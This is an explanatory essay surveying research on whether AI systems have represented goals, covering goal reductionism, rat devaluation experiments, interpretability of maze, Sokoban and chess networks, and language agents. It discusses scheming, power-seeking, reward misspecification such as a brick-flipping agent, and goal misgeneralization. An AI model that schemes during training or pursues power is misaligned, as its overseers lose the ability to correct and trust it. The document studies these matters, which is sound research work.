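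In a messy mind, values and abilities can also be difficult to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's horror would distract him and he would handle the animals more gently. If Bob's goal were the content of a slot, his reason for taking the job would make no difference to how well he did it. (Carlsmith adds that many people do perform well for purely instrumental reasons, such as spies who work in governments they despise.)

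This affects how training can change a network. If the network has a goal slot, a small change to the weights might replace the goal, and all the network's abilities would immediately serve the new one. If it has no slot, giving it a different goal may require changing its heuristics and patterns of attention.

A system with messy goals can still be harmful. Carlsmith considers messiness "quite compatible" with worries about AIs that seek power or pursue the wrong ends, and cites humans as evidence. The human example shows that messy goals and power-seeking can occur together, but not how often they would in AIs.

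### The case for goal reductionism

Carlsmith drew his distinction in a report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The report also discusses a "counting argument" that training seems more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs fairly specific goals.

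Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks never generalise beyond their training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two numbers with up to four digits. The functions that fit those examples but get most other sums wrong vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly, yet networks learn to solve sums they have not seen.

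Someone might reply that counting works for goals even though it fails for behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed that if one variable explains another, we should assign equal probabilities only to the values of the more fundamental one. If goals explain behaviour, we could then count goals. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental **goal realism**. They defend **goal reductionism**, the view that an AI learns only heuristics, which different situations activate, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour.

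#### Goal slots are costly

Belrose and Pope argue that we should not expect training to produce a separate goal slot. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who explains that an engine able to serve *any* goal has to learn and keep information irrelevant to its present goal, and can't take full advantage of shortcuts that work only for that goal.

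This is a good reason to doubt that networks have goal slots, but it doesn't show that they lack goal representations. The two-unit network, for example, represents its destination without a slot. A system trained on many different tasks would also benefit more from flexible reasoning, which makes the drawbacks easier to justify.

#### An inner objective may not describe the whole system

Belrose and Pope next argue that even an AI with an explicit objective and an internal search, an optimizer in Hubinger's sense, need not behave as if that objective were its goal. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N possible plans for an operation. A classifier estimates the risk that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

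As an invented example, suppose the language model proposes a routine operation 90% of the time and an operation with extra checks 9.9% of the time. In the other 0.1% of its plans, staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The classifier estimates the risk of a lawsuit at 2% for the routine operation, 1% with extra checks and 0.1% for endless cleaning.

| Plans considered (N) | Routine operation | Extra checks | Endless cleaning |
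|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | Less than 0.01% | More than 99.99% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the system's behaviour changes with the number of plans it considers. With one plan, the classifier has no effect. With ten, the hospital becomes more careful, and with 10,000 it stops operating. Belrose and Pope say the inner objective acts like new evidence that shifts the language model's preferences among plans. They expect a very thorough search to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as endless cleaning, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital's managers or hack the server. The classifier learned from records of past operations, so there is no reason to expect it to give its best scores to blackmail or hacking.

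The example shows that an inner objective can fail to *summarise* a system's behaviour, but not that it fails to *cause* it. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that predicts how fast patients recover, a system that considers ten plans would choose differently from the same proposals. The example also depends on the hospital's unusual setup, in which a separate model that doesn't share the objective proposes all the plans. STRIPS, by contrast, builds its plans by working back from its goal formula, so the formula is a very good description of what they would achieve.

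Belrose and Pope acknowledge that an optimizer that emerged in training would probably be more complicated than the hospital's. They think it would still use scores to select among internal computations, and that any further biases in this process would widen the gap between the inner objective and the system's behaviour. This seems to depend on the system, since a better search method could also bring behaviour closer to the objective, as it does in STRIPS.

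#### Behaviour comes before the attribution of goals

According to Belrose and Pope, an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible scenario, because a change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. In philosophical terms, goals *supervene* on behaviour. Belrose and Pope take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals, though they concede that the argument isn't conclusive. Someone could also reduce goals directly to brain states.

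A thermostat shows a further weakness in the argument. Its setting can't change without changing when the heating would come on, so the setting supervenes on the thermostat's behaviour. Yet the setting explains why the heating comes on at 18°C, and not the other way round. The same is true of the map robot's stored destination.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal has a precise content hidden behind the behaviour. Fodor argued that natural selection could not produce frogs that aim at flies in particular, because snapping at small black dots would have fed them equally well. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg replied that Fodor wrongly assumed that a frog's goal has a precise content. Following Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope think that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

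They see a practical advantage in this view, since researchers can predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. They admit that the data may contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. Those situations often matter most for safety, so the advantage is smaller than it first appears.

#### Can an AI pursue goals if goal realism is false?

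In reply, one commenter granted that the counting argument is weak but still expected AIs to have goals, because people will deliberately design AIs that have goals in the ordinary sense and robustly try to achieve them. Some of those goals will not be what the designers intended. This argument does not require a strong form of goal realism.

This reply seems right. A reductionist can describe such an AI as one whose behaviour brings about a certain outcome under many conditions, which is what having a goal means on the dispositional account. Calling the goal a summary does not make a harmful outcome less harmful, so reductionism provides little reassurance by itself. Reassurance has to come from the further claim that training usually makes AIs behave as intended in new situations, which has to be tested by experiment.

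In comments on the essay, other readers defended a revised counting argument that gives simpler possibilities more weight, because a simple function corresponds to more settings of a network's weights. A weighted count does not imply that networks fail to generalise, so the comparison with addition no longer refutes it. However, one reader doubted that counting contributes much to the argument once some possibilities are far more probable than others.

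### Rats that learn to dislike their reward

The hypothesis that a represented goal guides behaviour sometimes makes different predictions from the hypothesis that a habit does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about their goals. Psychologists have done something similar with rats for decades, in a procedure called **outcome devaluation**.

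A hungry rat might press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it. Alternatively, the sight of the lever might trigger pressing directly, because food has followed presses before. During training, both kinds of rat press the lever and eat. They should behave differently if they stop wanting the food before they next see the lever.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), were the first to report such a difference after using illness to make the food unattractive. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Over several pairings, these rats came to eat fewer pellets than rats that had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the pellets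 pressed it less.

The details of the procedure matter. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a typical version, which takes place after the rats have learned to press:

1. On each of three days, every rat gets 40 free deliveries of the food. One group then receives an injection of lithium chloride and the other an injection of salt water.
2. The next day, the rats spend 10 minutes with the lever, but pressing it produces no food.
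3. A day later, they spend 15 minutes with the lever and pressing does produce food, which allows the experimenters to check that the first group really has come to dislike it.

In the first step, the rats get the food without pressing the lever, so illness never follows a press. The second step provides no food because a rat that pressed out of habit could otherwise learn from each unpleasant mouthful to press less. To press less from the start of this step, a rat has to combine what it learned during training, that pressing produces this food, with what it learned later, that the food is unpleasant. A habit that links the lever directly to pressing contains no information about the food, so it would not change.

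### What happens after more training

With enough practice, pressing can become insensitive to the value of the food. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012), researchers tested three groups of rats after extended training. One group had worked for a sugar solution and the other two for a solution that also contained alcohol. In the test without rewards, rats that had learned to associate the solution with illness did not press significantly less than the other rats in their group. This result can't rule out a small effect, but it differs clearly from Adams and Dickinson's.

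The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) learned which of two levers to press when a particular signal appeared. Lithium chloride then put half of them off the sugar pellets used as a reward. In a test without food, the two halves still chose the correct lever and pressed it about equally often. When the pellets returned, the rats that disliked them pressed less than the others.

This second test shows that the rats had learned to dislike the pellets, so the first result did not come from a failure to make them unpleasant. The dislike did not affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again. The rats may still have represented the food, as the table robot might have the word "laboratory" in memory that no process reads, but they apparently lacked a representation of the food's current value that guided the pressing.

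The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of training. On some schedules, a rat earns more food the faster it presses. On others, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra. Experiments by Dickinson and others suggest that devaluation tends to reduce pressing more on the first kind of schedule, where food depends more closely on what the rat does. Yet one of the 2012 groups, which had trained on the first kind of schedule, was also insensitive to devaluation after extended training.

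Drugs can also change the balance. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* found that earlier exposure to amphetamine made habits form faster, and that blocking one type of dopamine receptor reversed this effect. Such results fit the view of Dickinson (2016), quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, that two separable processes control learned actions, one goal-directed and the other habitual. Habits also resemble the instincts of Carlsmith's bond trader, which work well until the market changes.

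The goal-directed process also has limits. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry. The value that guided their pressing seems to have fallen only once they had discovered that the pellets were less attractive on a full stomach.

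### Can the dispositional account absorb these results?

Okasha reports that Dickinson used such findings to develop two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to whether the action causes that outcome. To meet the second criterion, for example, the animal must be able to learn that an experimenter has made food depend on a different action. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Critics have objected that the causal criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new causal connections.

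Both criteria concern what the animal would do if conditions changed, so a dispositionalist can adopt them. They can say that a moderately trained rat is disposed to press only while it values the food, whereas an overtrained rat is disposed to press whether or not it does. The experiment varied the food's value, which ordinary training holds constant, just as putting a crate in the corridor changes the delivery robots' usual conditions. Dispositionalists can therefore distinguish goals from habits, as long as they test what happens when the outcome's value changes.

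Dispositionalists also have to choose the outcome carefully. If it is "food arrives", the overtrained rat looks more persistent, because it keeps pressing after the other rat has slowed down. To get the intended answer, they have to make the outcome something like "the rat gets food that it wants", and then wanting needs a dispositional definition too. They could define wanting the pellets by whether the rat would eat them when they are in front of it, which experimenters can measure separately from its pressing.

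Explaining *why* the moderately trained rats press less is harder. They had never experienced illness after a press, so some internal state must have connected pressing with the food and its new value. A dispositionalist can reply, as in the case of Rudolfo the alien tax lawyer, that the state matters only for the behaviour it produces. Tugby's view that goal-directedness is a real power allows a stronger answer, because goals could then explain behaviour even on a dispositional account. Researchers would still have to discover how the brain produces that power.

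The representational hypothesis has a practical advantage because it gave psychologists a reason to run the devaluation test and predicted what a goal-directed rat would do. A record of presses during training would not have suggested that two rats pressing at the same rate might respond differently to devaluation. This is a good reason to look for representations, but it doesn't prove that having a goal means having a representation of it.

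No experiment on behaviour can settle that last question. Okasha points out that if having real intentions differs from behaving in every way as if one had them, no behavioural test can detect the difference. The disagreement between Shimi and Ngo about systems that always behave alike therefore remains unresolved. If systems have behaved alike only in the situations seen so far, a represented goal and a habit can lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by changing the value of the outcome or by examining the mechanism directly.

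## Searching for goal representations inside game-playing networks

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program that solves mazes might search for a route or follow good rules of thumb, and that both can produce the same path. To find out which it does, researchers have to look inside the program. Games are convenient for this because researchers know what the player is supposed to achieve, can guess what a plan would look like, and can generate thousands of new situations.

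### Three tests for a represented goal

Suppose a network steers a delivery robot, and researchers suspect that some of its activations represent the destination. They can check this with three tests, each harder to pass than the one before.

| Test | What researchers do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Train a probe on the activations | The probe identifies the destination in new cases |
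| Intervention | Change the activations while the network runs | The robot's behaviour changes |
| Retargeting | Replace the activations with those for another destination | The robot goes to the other destination and copes with obstacles on the way |

Passing the readout test shows only that the activations contain the information. For example, a probe could identify a destination written in the table robot's memory even if no part of the program reads it. A probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the network's raw input or on an untrained network's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also tries to limit how much planning its decoder can do by itself.

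The intervention test shows that the activations affect the robot's behavior, but not what they represent, since cutting the wires to its motors would also change what it does. In the retargeting test, researchers would have to change both units of the two-unit network together to redirect the robot, because changing only one can leave it with no destination.

**Activation patching** is a more careful intervention, which replaces some activations with those from another run to see whether behaviour changes. If the two runs differ in only one respect, such as the destination, a change in behaviour is easier to interpret than one caused by inserting arbitrary numbers.

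A network that fails a test may still have a goal representation, because the researchers may have used the wrong method. Suppose another network has two units, A and B, which are each +1 or −1, and the robot goes to the laboratory when they are equal and to the kitchen when they differ. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, but the network could compute the destination perfectly by multiplying A by B.

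*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of how small language models plan ahead, reports a similar failure in practice. Methods that work on the main stream of activations between layers located factual knowledge but missed planning that another method had found. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers failed to identify a network's task from its weights, but that result is inconclusive because another method might succeed.

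### Targets, plans and preferences

Researchers could also mistake three things in the map robot for one another. Its map gives the laboratory's *location*, its search produces a *plan* for getting there, and its stored destination makes it go to the laboratory and not the kitchen. The stored destination is a *preference*, in the minimal sense that it selects one outcome over others.

Moving the laboratory's label on the map sends the robot to a different room, but the robot still has the goal of reaching the laboratory. A network can therefore appear to pass the retargeting test when researchers have changed only its representation of the goal's location.

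A preference may also have no representation of its own. Engineers could build a robot that always goes to whichever room its map labels "laboratory". It would represent a location and a plan, but its preference for the laboratory would be built in, like the directive to search in STRIPS. The robot would have no stored preference that someone could change to send it to the kitchen, though they could trick it into going there by moving the label.

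### A maze network that tracks the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to locate goal representations in a trained policy network. The network controls a mouse in a maze, choosing a direction at each step from a picture of the maze. It has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small calculation all over an image, so its activations form grids, called channels, that roughly match the layout of the maze.

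Other researchers had trained the network on mazes with cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. This is an example of **goal misgeneralization**, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of them, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right in 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps, although the mouse can't walk through walls. Nearby cheese seems to trigger the mouse to pursue it, much as the sight of a cookie jar triggers reaching in Carlsmith's example.

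The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

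To test retargeting, Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the correct steps. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track it.

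The network thus passes the intervention test and partly passes the retargeting test, but only for the cheese's location. The edit makes the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, but doesn't give it a goal other than cheese.

Another experiment came closer to testing the preference. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but the effect was often the same as if the network could not see the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese, though one might expect it to have some effect if the vector represented how strongly the network is drawn to cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting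 it did not keep the mouse away.

Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several context-dependent goals, and call its goal representations redundant, distributed and retargetable. This seems right for the representations of the cheese's location. But they did not find a state that represents the network's preference for cheese over the corner, and the influence of distance suggests there may be no single such state.

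### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. This makes planning useful, and a plan has a recognisable form, a series of squares and directions.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network for such games. It learns by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in planning module or explicit model of how the game works. The Sokoban versions run their three layers three times before each move and keep some activations from one move to the next. They solve more levels when they have extra time to compute before the first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

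Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in one of these networks. They trained probes to predict whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. The simplest probes received only the square's 32 activations in one layer, but they did far better than probes that received the board itself.

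Together, the answers for all the squares form arrows that usually trace routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

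To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route "never" and to place an arrow at the start of the long route, pointing along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random changes of similar size.

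| Success rate in 200 levels of each type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long route, probe's changes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player takes the long route, random changes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route, probe's changes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box takes the long route, random changes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, but much less often. The network competently carries out the plan the researchers give it, so the plan passes a version of the retargeting test. The network's goal doesn't change, because it still puts every box on a target.

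#### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network and found that they could read its plans directly. Of its 96 channels, 59 are "path channels". For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the network will push a box to the right from there. Of the other 37, eight hold the locations of targets, boxes or the player, eight represent the next move, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

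When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

They also compared editing the channels with editing activations through probes. Editing the box channels made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the channels that represent the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both are lower partly because these channels affect the next move only when the player isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The readout and intervention tests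 can therefore give different results in a real network, because a probe can predict well from activations that do not control the behaviour.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained much of how the network plans. Some of its weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, the network produces negative values there, which spread back along the route and erase it so that another can replace it. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through it. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately.

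#### Where the preference for short routes comes from

During training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, so shorter solutions earned more. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels select routes without representing and comparing their lengths. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one usually connects its box to a target first and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

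The preference for short routes is inexplicit in Cummins's sense, because it comes from the order in which things happen, as does the early queen move of the CHESS program that checks its queen last. The more basic preference for getting boxes onto targets seems similar. Target locations have their own channels, but the network's fixed weights start routes at those locations.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is nevertheless a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They point out that the path channels act somewhat like a score: targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network picks the strongest one. This is a reasonable argument that the network searches and evaluates. It is less clear that the network represents an objective *explicitly*, as Hubinger's definition requires, because the same activations both represent a route and score it. There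 seems to be no separate objective that someone could replace with another. Ngo's question about what "explicitly" means therefore applies to a real network as well as to human brains.

The evidence for learned planning now extends beyond this design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied their probing method to four larger recurrent networks with one to eight layers. The results suggest that shallower networks plan less before each move but catch up by continuing to plan over several moves. But all these networks play simple grid games, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether networks of any type learn to plan in any environment.

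### Chess without search at run time

Chess engines such as Stockfish examine a very large number of continuations before choosing a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to imitate Stockfish's evaluations without searching. The training data contained 15 billion evaluations from 10 million games. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

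*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The copy is imperfect, and *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) gives the best version's move accuracy as 63.5%.

Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network can play chess very well without using a search program during play. The network can't be relying mainly on memorised positions, because chess has far too many. But its playing strength doesn't show whether it uses many rules of thumb or works out future moves within its layers.

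#### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question in a similar network, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines a network with a search program. The researchers removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to examine.

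In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until later.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the original best move was no longer good. They chose changes that hardly affected a weaker network's output, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to explain the effect. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability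 of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square they had altered, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

They also found a connection that carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. It depends on a single number among about 1.5 million that control how information passes between squares. Setting this number to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

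These results are strong evidence that the network represents part of a plan and uses it, at least in some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Many of these involve a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply did not go to the same square as the first move. The experiments followed only the best line of play, whereas a search compares several lines.

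In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

#### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

A network can also compute the right plan without following it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final, move-choosing stage of the same Leela network to the activations of earlier layers, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the complete network chose another.

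Look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching experiments, they saw the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers seemed to give more weight to safety.

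To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its choice of move. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network also failed some it had solved before.

Training did not reward caution in these positions. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. The network seems to have learned caution from ordinary positions, where it usually helps, and applied it to these puzzles even though it doesn't help there.

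This limits what the intervention test can establish. The represented plan affects the probability of the winning move, but not enough to determine which move the network plays. Someone who found the plan and assumed the network would follow it would have predicted the wrong move thousands of times.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar case in another Leela network. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "one of my pawns is here". In one position, White's queen could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they switched off the feature for White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues trace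 the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence. This supports Sandmann's explanation, but the detailed analysis covers only one position.

Lin and colleagues also found look-ahead in one of their examples. Different candidate moves depended on largely separate features, and the two leading moves shared, on average, only 7% of their most influential features. The network therefore seems to assess moves side by side, unlike STRIPS, which builds a plan one step at a time.

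#### What a preference would be in chess

Chess has no fixed target comparable to the cheese, because checkmate can happen almost anywhere on the board. A preference for winning would have to be something like a representation of how good a position is, which the network uses to choose moves. Leela has a second output that predicts the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. But the network produces these ratings when it is given the resulting positions, so they don't show that it had the same information when it chose its move.

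Lin and colleagues found features inside the network that are active mainly when the predicted result is very good or very bad. These features pass something like a readout test for value. To establish that they represent a preference, researchers would also have to show that the network uses them to choose between moves.

Sandmann's experiment is closer to changing a preference, since the network became bolder and still played well. But pushing activations in a certain direction can change a tendency even if no state in the network represents safety. Sandmann and colleagues say they can't describe precisely how the network implements its caution.

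### Where the networks fall among the four grades

The grades that applied to STRIPS and CHESS also apply to these networks, but different parts of the same network fall into different grades.

| Network | Target location | Plan | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Distributed over at least 11 channels | Not examined | Not located, and varies with the distance to the cheese |
| Sokoban | Held in separate channels | Distributed over 59 path channels | Apparently inexplicit in the flow of control |
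| Chess, Ruoss and colleagues | No fixed target | Not established | Not established |
| Chess, Leela | No fixed target | Distributed over squares and layers, in some positions | Some features track value, but their role in choosing moves is unclear |

None of the studies found a goal slot. The maze network comes closest, because changing one activation can send the mouse somewhere else, but the edit works only partly and changes only the apparent position of the cheese. The network's target belongs in the second grade, distributed representations that the system uses, as do the plans in the Sokoban networks and in Leela. Playing strength alone is not enough to grade Ruoss's network.

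*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that an agent that appears to have a simple goal will represent it explicitly. The maze and Sokoban networks support the weaker claim that such agents often represent where the goal is or how to reach it. The networks' preferences for cheese or for boxes on targets may be encoded in the weights that process these representations.

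Whether this is enough for the representational account depends on what the account counts as representing the outcome. A Sokoban plan that ends with a box on each target represents the outcome as well as the route, and it guides what the network does, so there is a good case that the network has a represented goal. The case is weaker for the maze network because its channels represent the place where the outcome would happen. To make either network pursue something entirely different, such as keeping boxes away from targets, an engineer would probably have to change its weights.

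## Where a language-model agent's goal is held

None of the game-playing networks had a goal slot, but engineers build something like one into language-model agents. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It becomes an agent when a program repeatedly gives it a description of a situation and carries out the actions described in its output. The text it receives, called the prompt, normally includes an instruction about what to achieve.

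Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot, and its prompt contains the sentence "Take the samples to the laboratory". If someone changes the last word to "kitchen", the robot goes to the kitchen, although the model's weights and the map haven't changed. The goal is as easy to find and replace as the goal list in STRIPS.

STRIPS applies fixed logical rules to its goal formula, whereas a language model interprets its instruction using weights adjusted by training. Training may also leave dispositions that the prompt doesn't mention, such as agreeing too readily with the user, and these can conflict with the explicit goal in the prompt.

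### The argument that written goals make agents safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that keeping an AI's goals in ordinary language makes it much easier to control. A language agent, as they use the term, is a language model combined with files of sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations.

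Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. A program records what the agent observes. The language model then rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day. An agent called Sam Moore woke up one day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking for votes, and by the end the whole town was discussing his chances.

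Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design helps with three problems. One is that designers may reward the wrong thing in training. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an AI to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. With a language agent, a designer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

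Another problem is goal misgeneralization, as in the maze network that sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese. In a similar experiment, an AI was trained to open chests with keys in environments where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful and chests were few, it still opened chests but collected more keys than it needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predict that a language agent told to open chests would collect only the keys it needed.

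The third problem is that people can't easily read a network's reasons from its weights. They can read a language agent's files and could have a less capable AI check them for dangerous plans.

To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from probabilities Carlsmith gave for four steps towards a catastrophe. Each is the probability of a step given that people have built an AI with general abilities and that the earlier steps have happened.

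| Step | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar systems that might seek power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
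| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The reduced figures illustrate the argument and don't come from measurements. They also include a guess that developers will choose this design over others.

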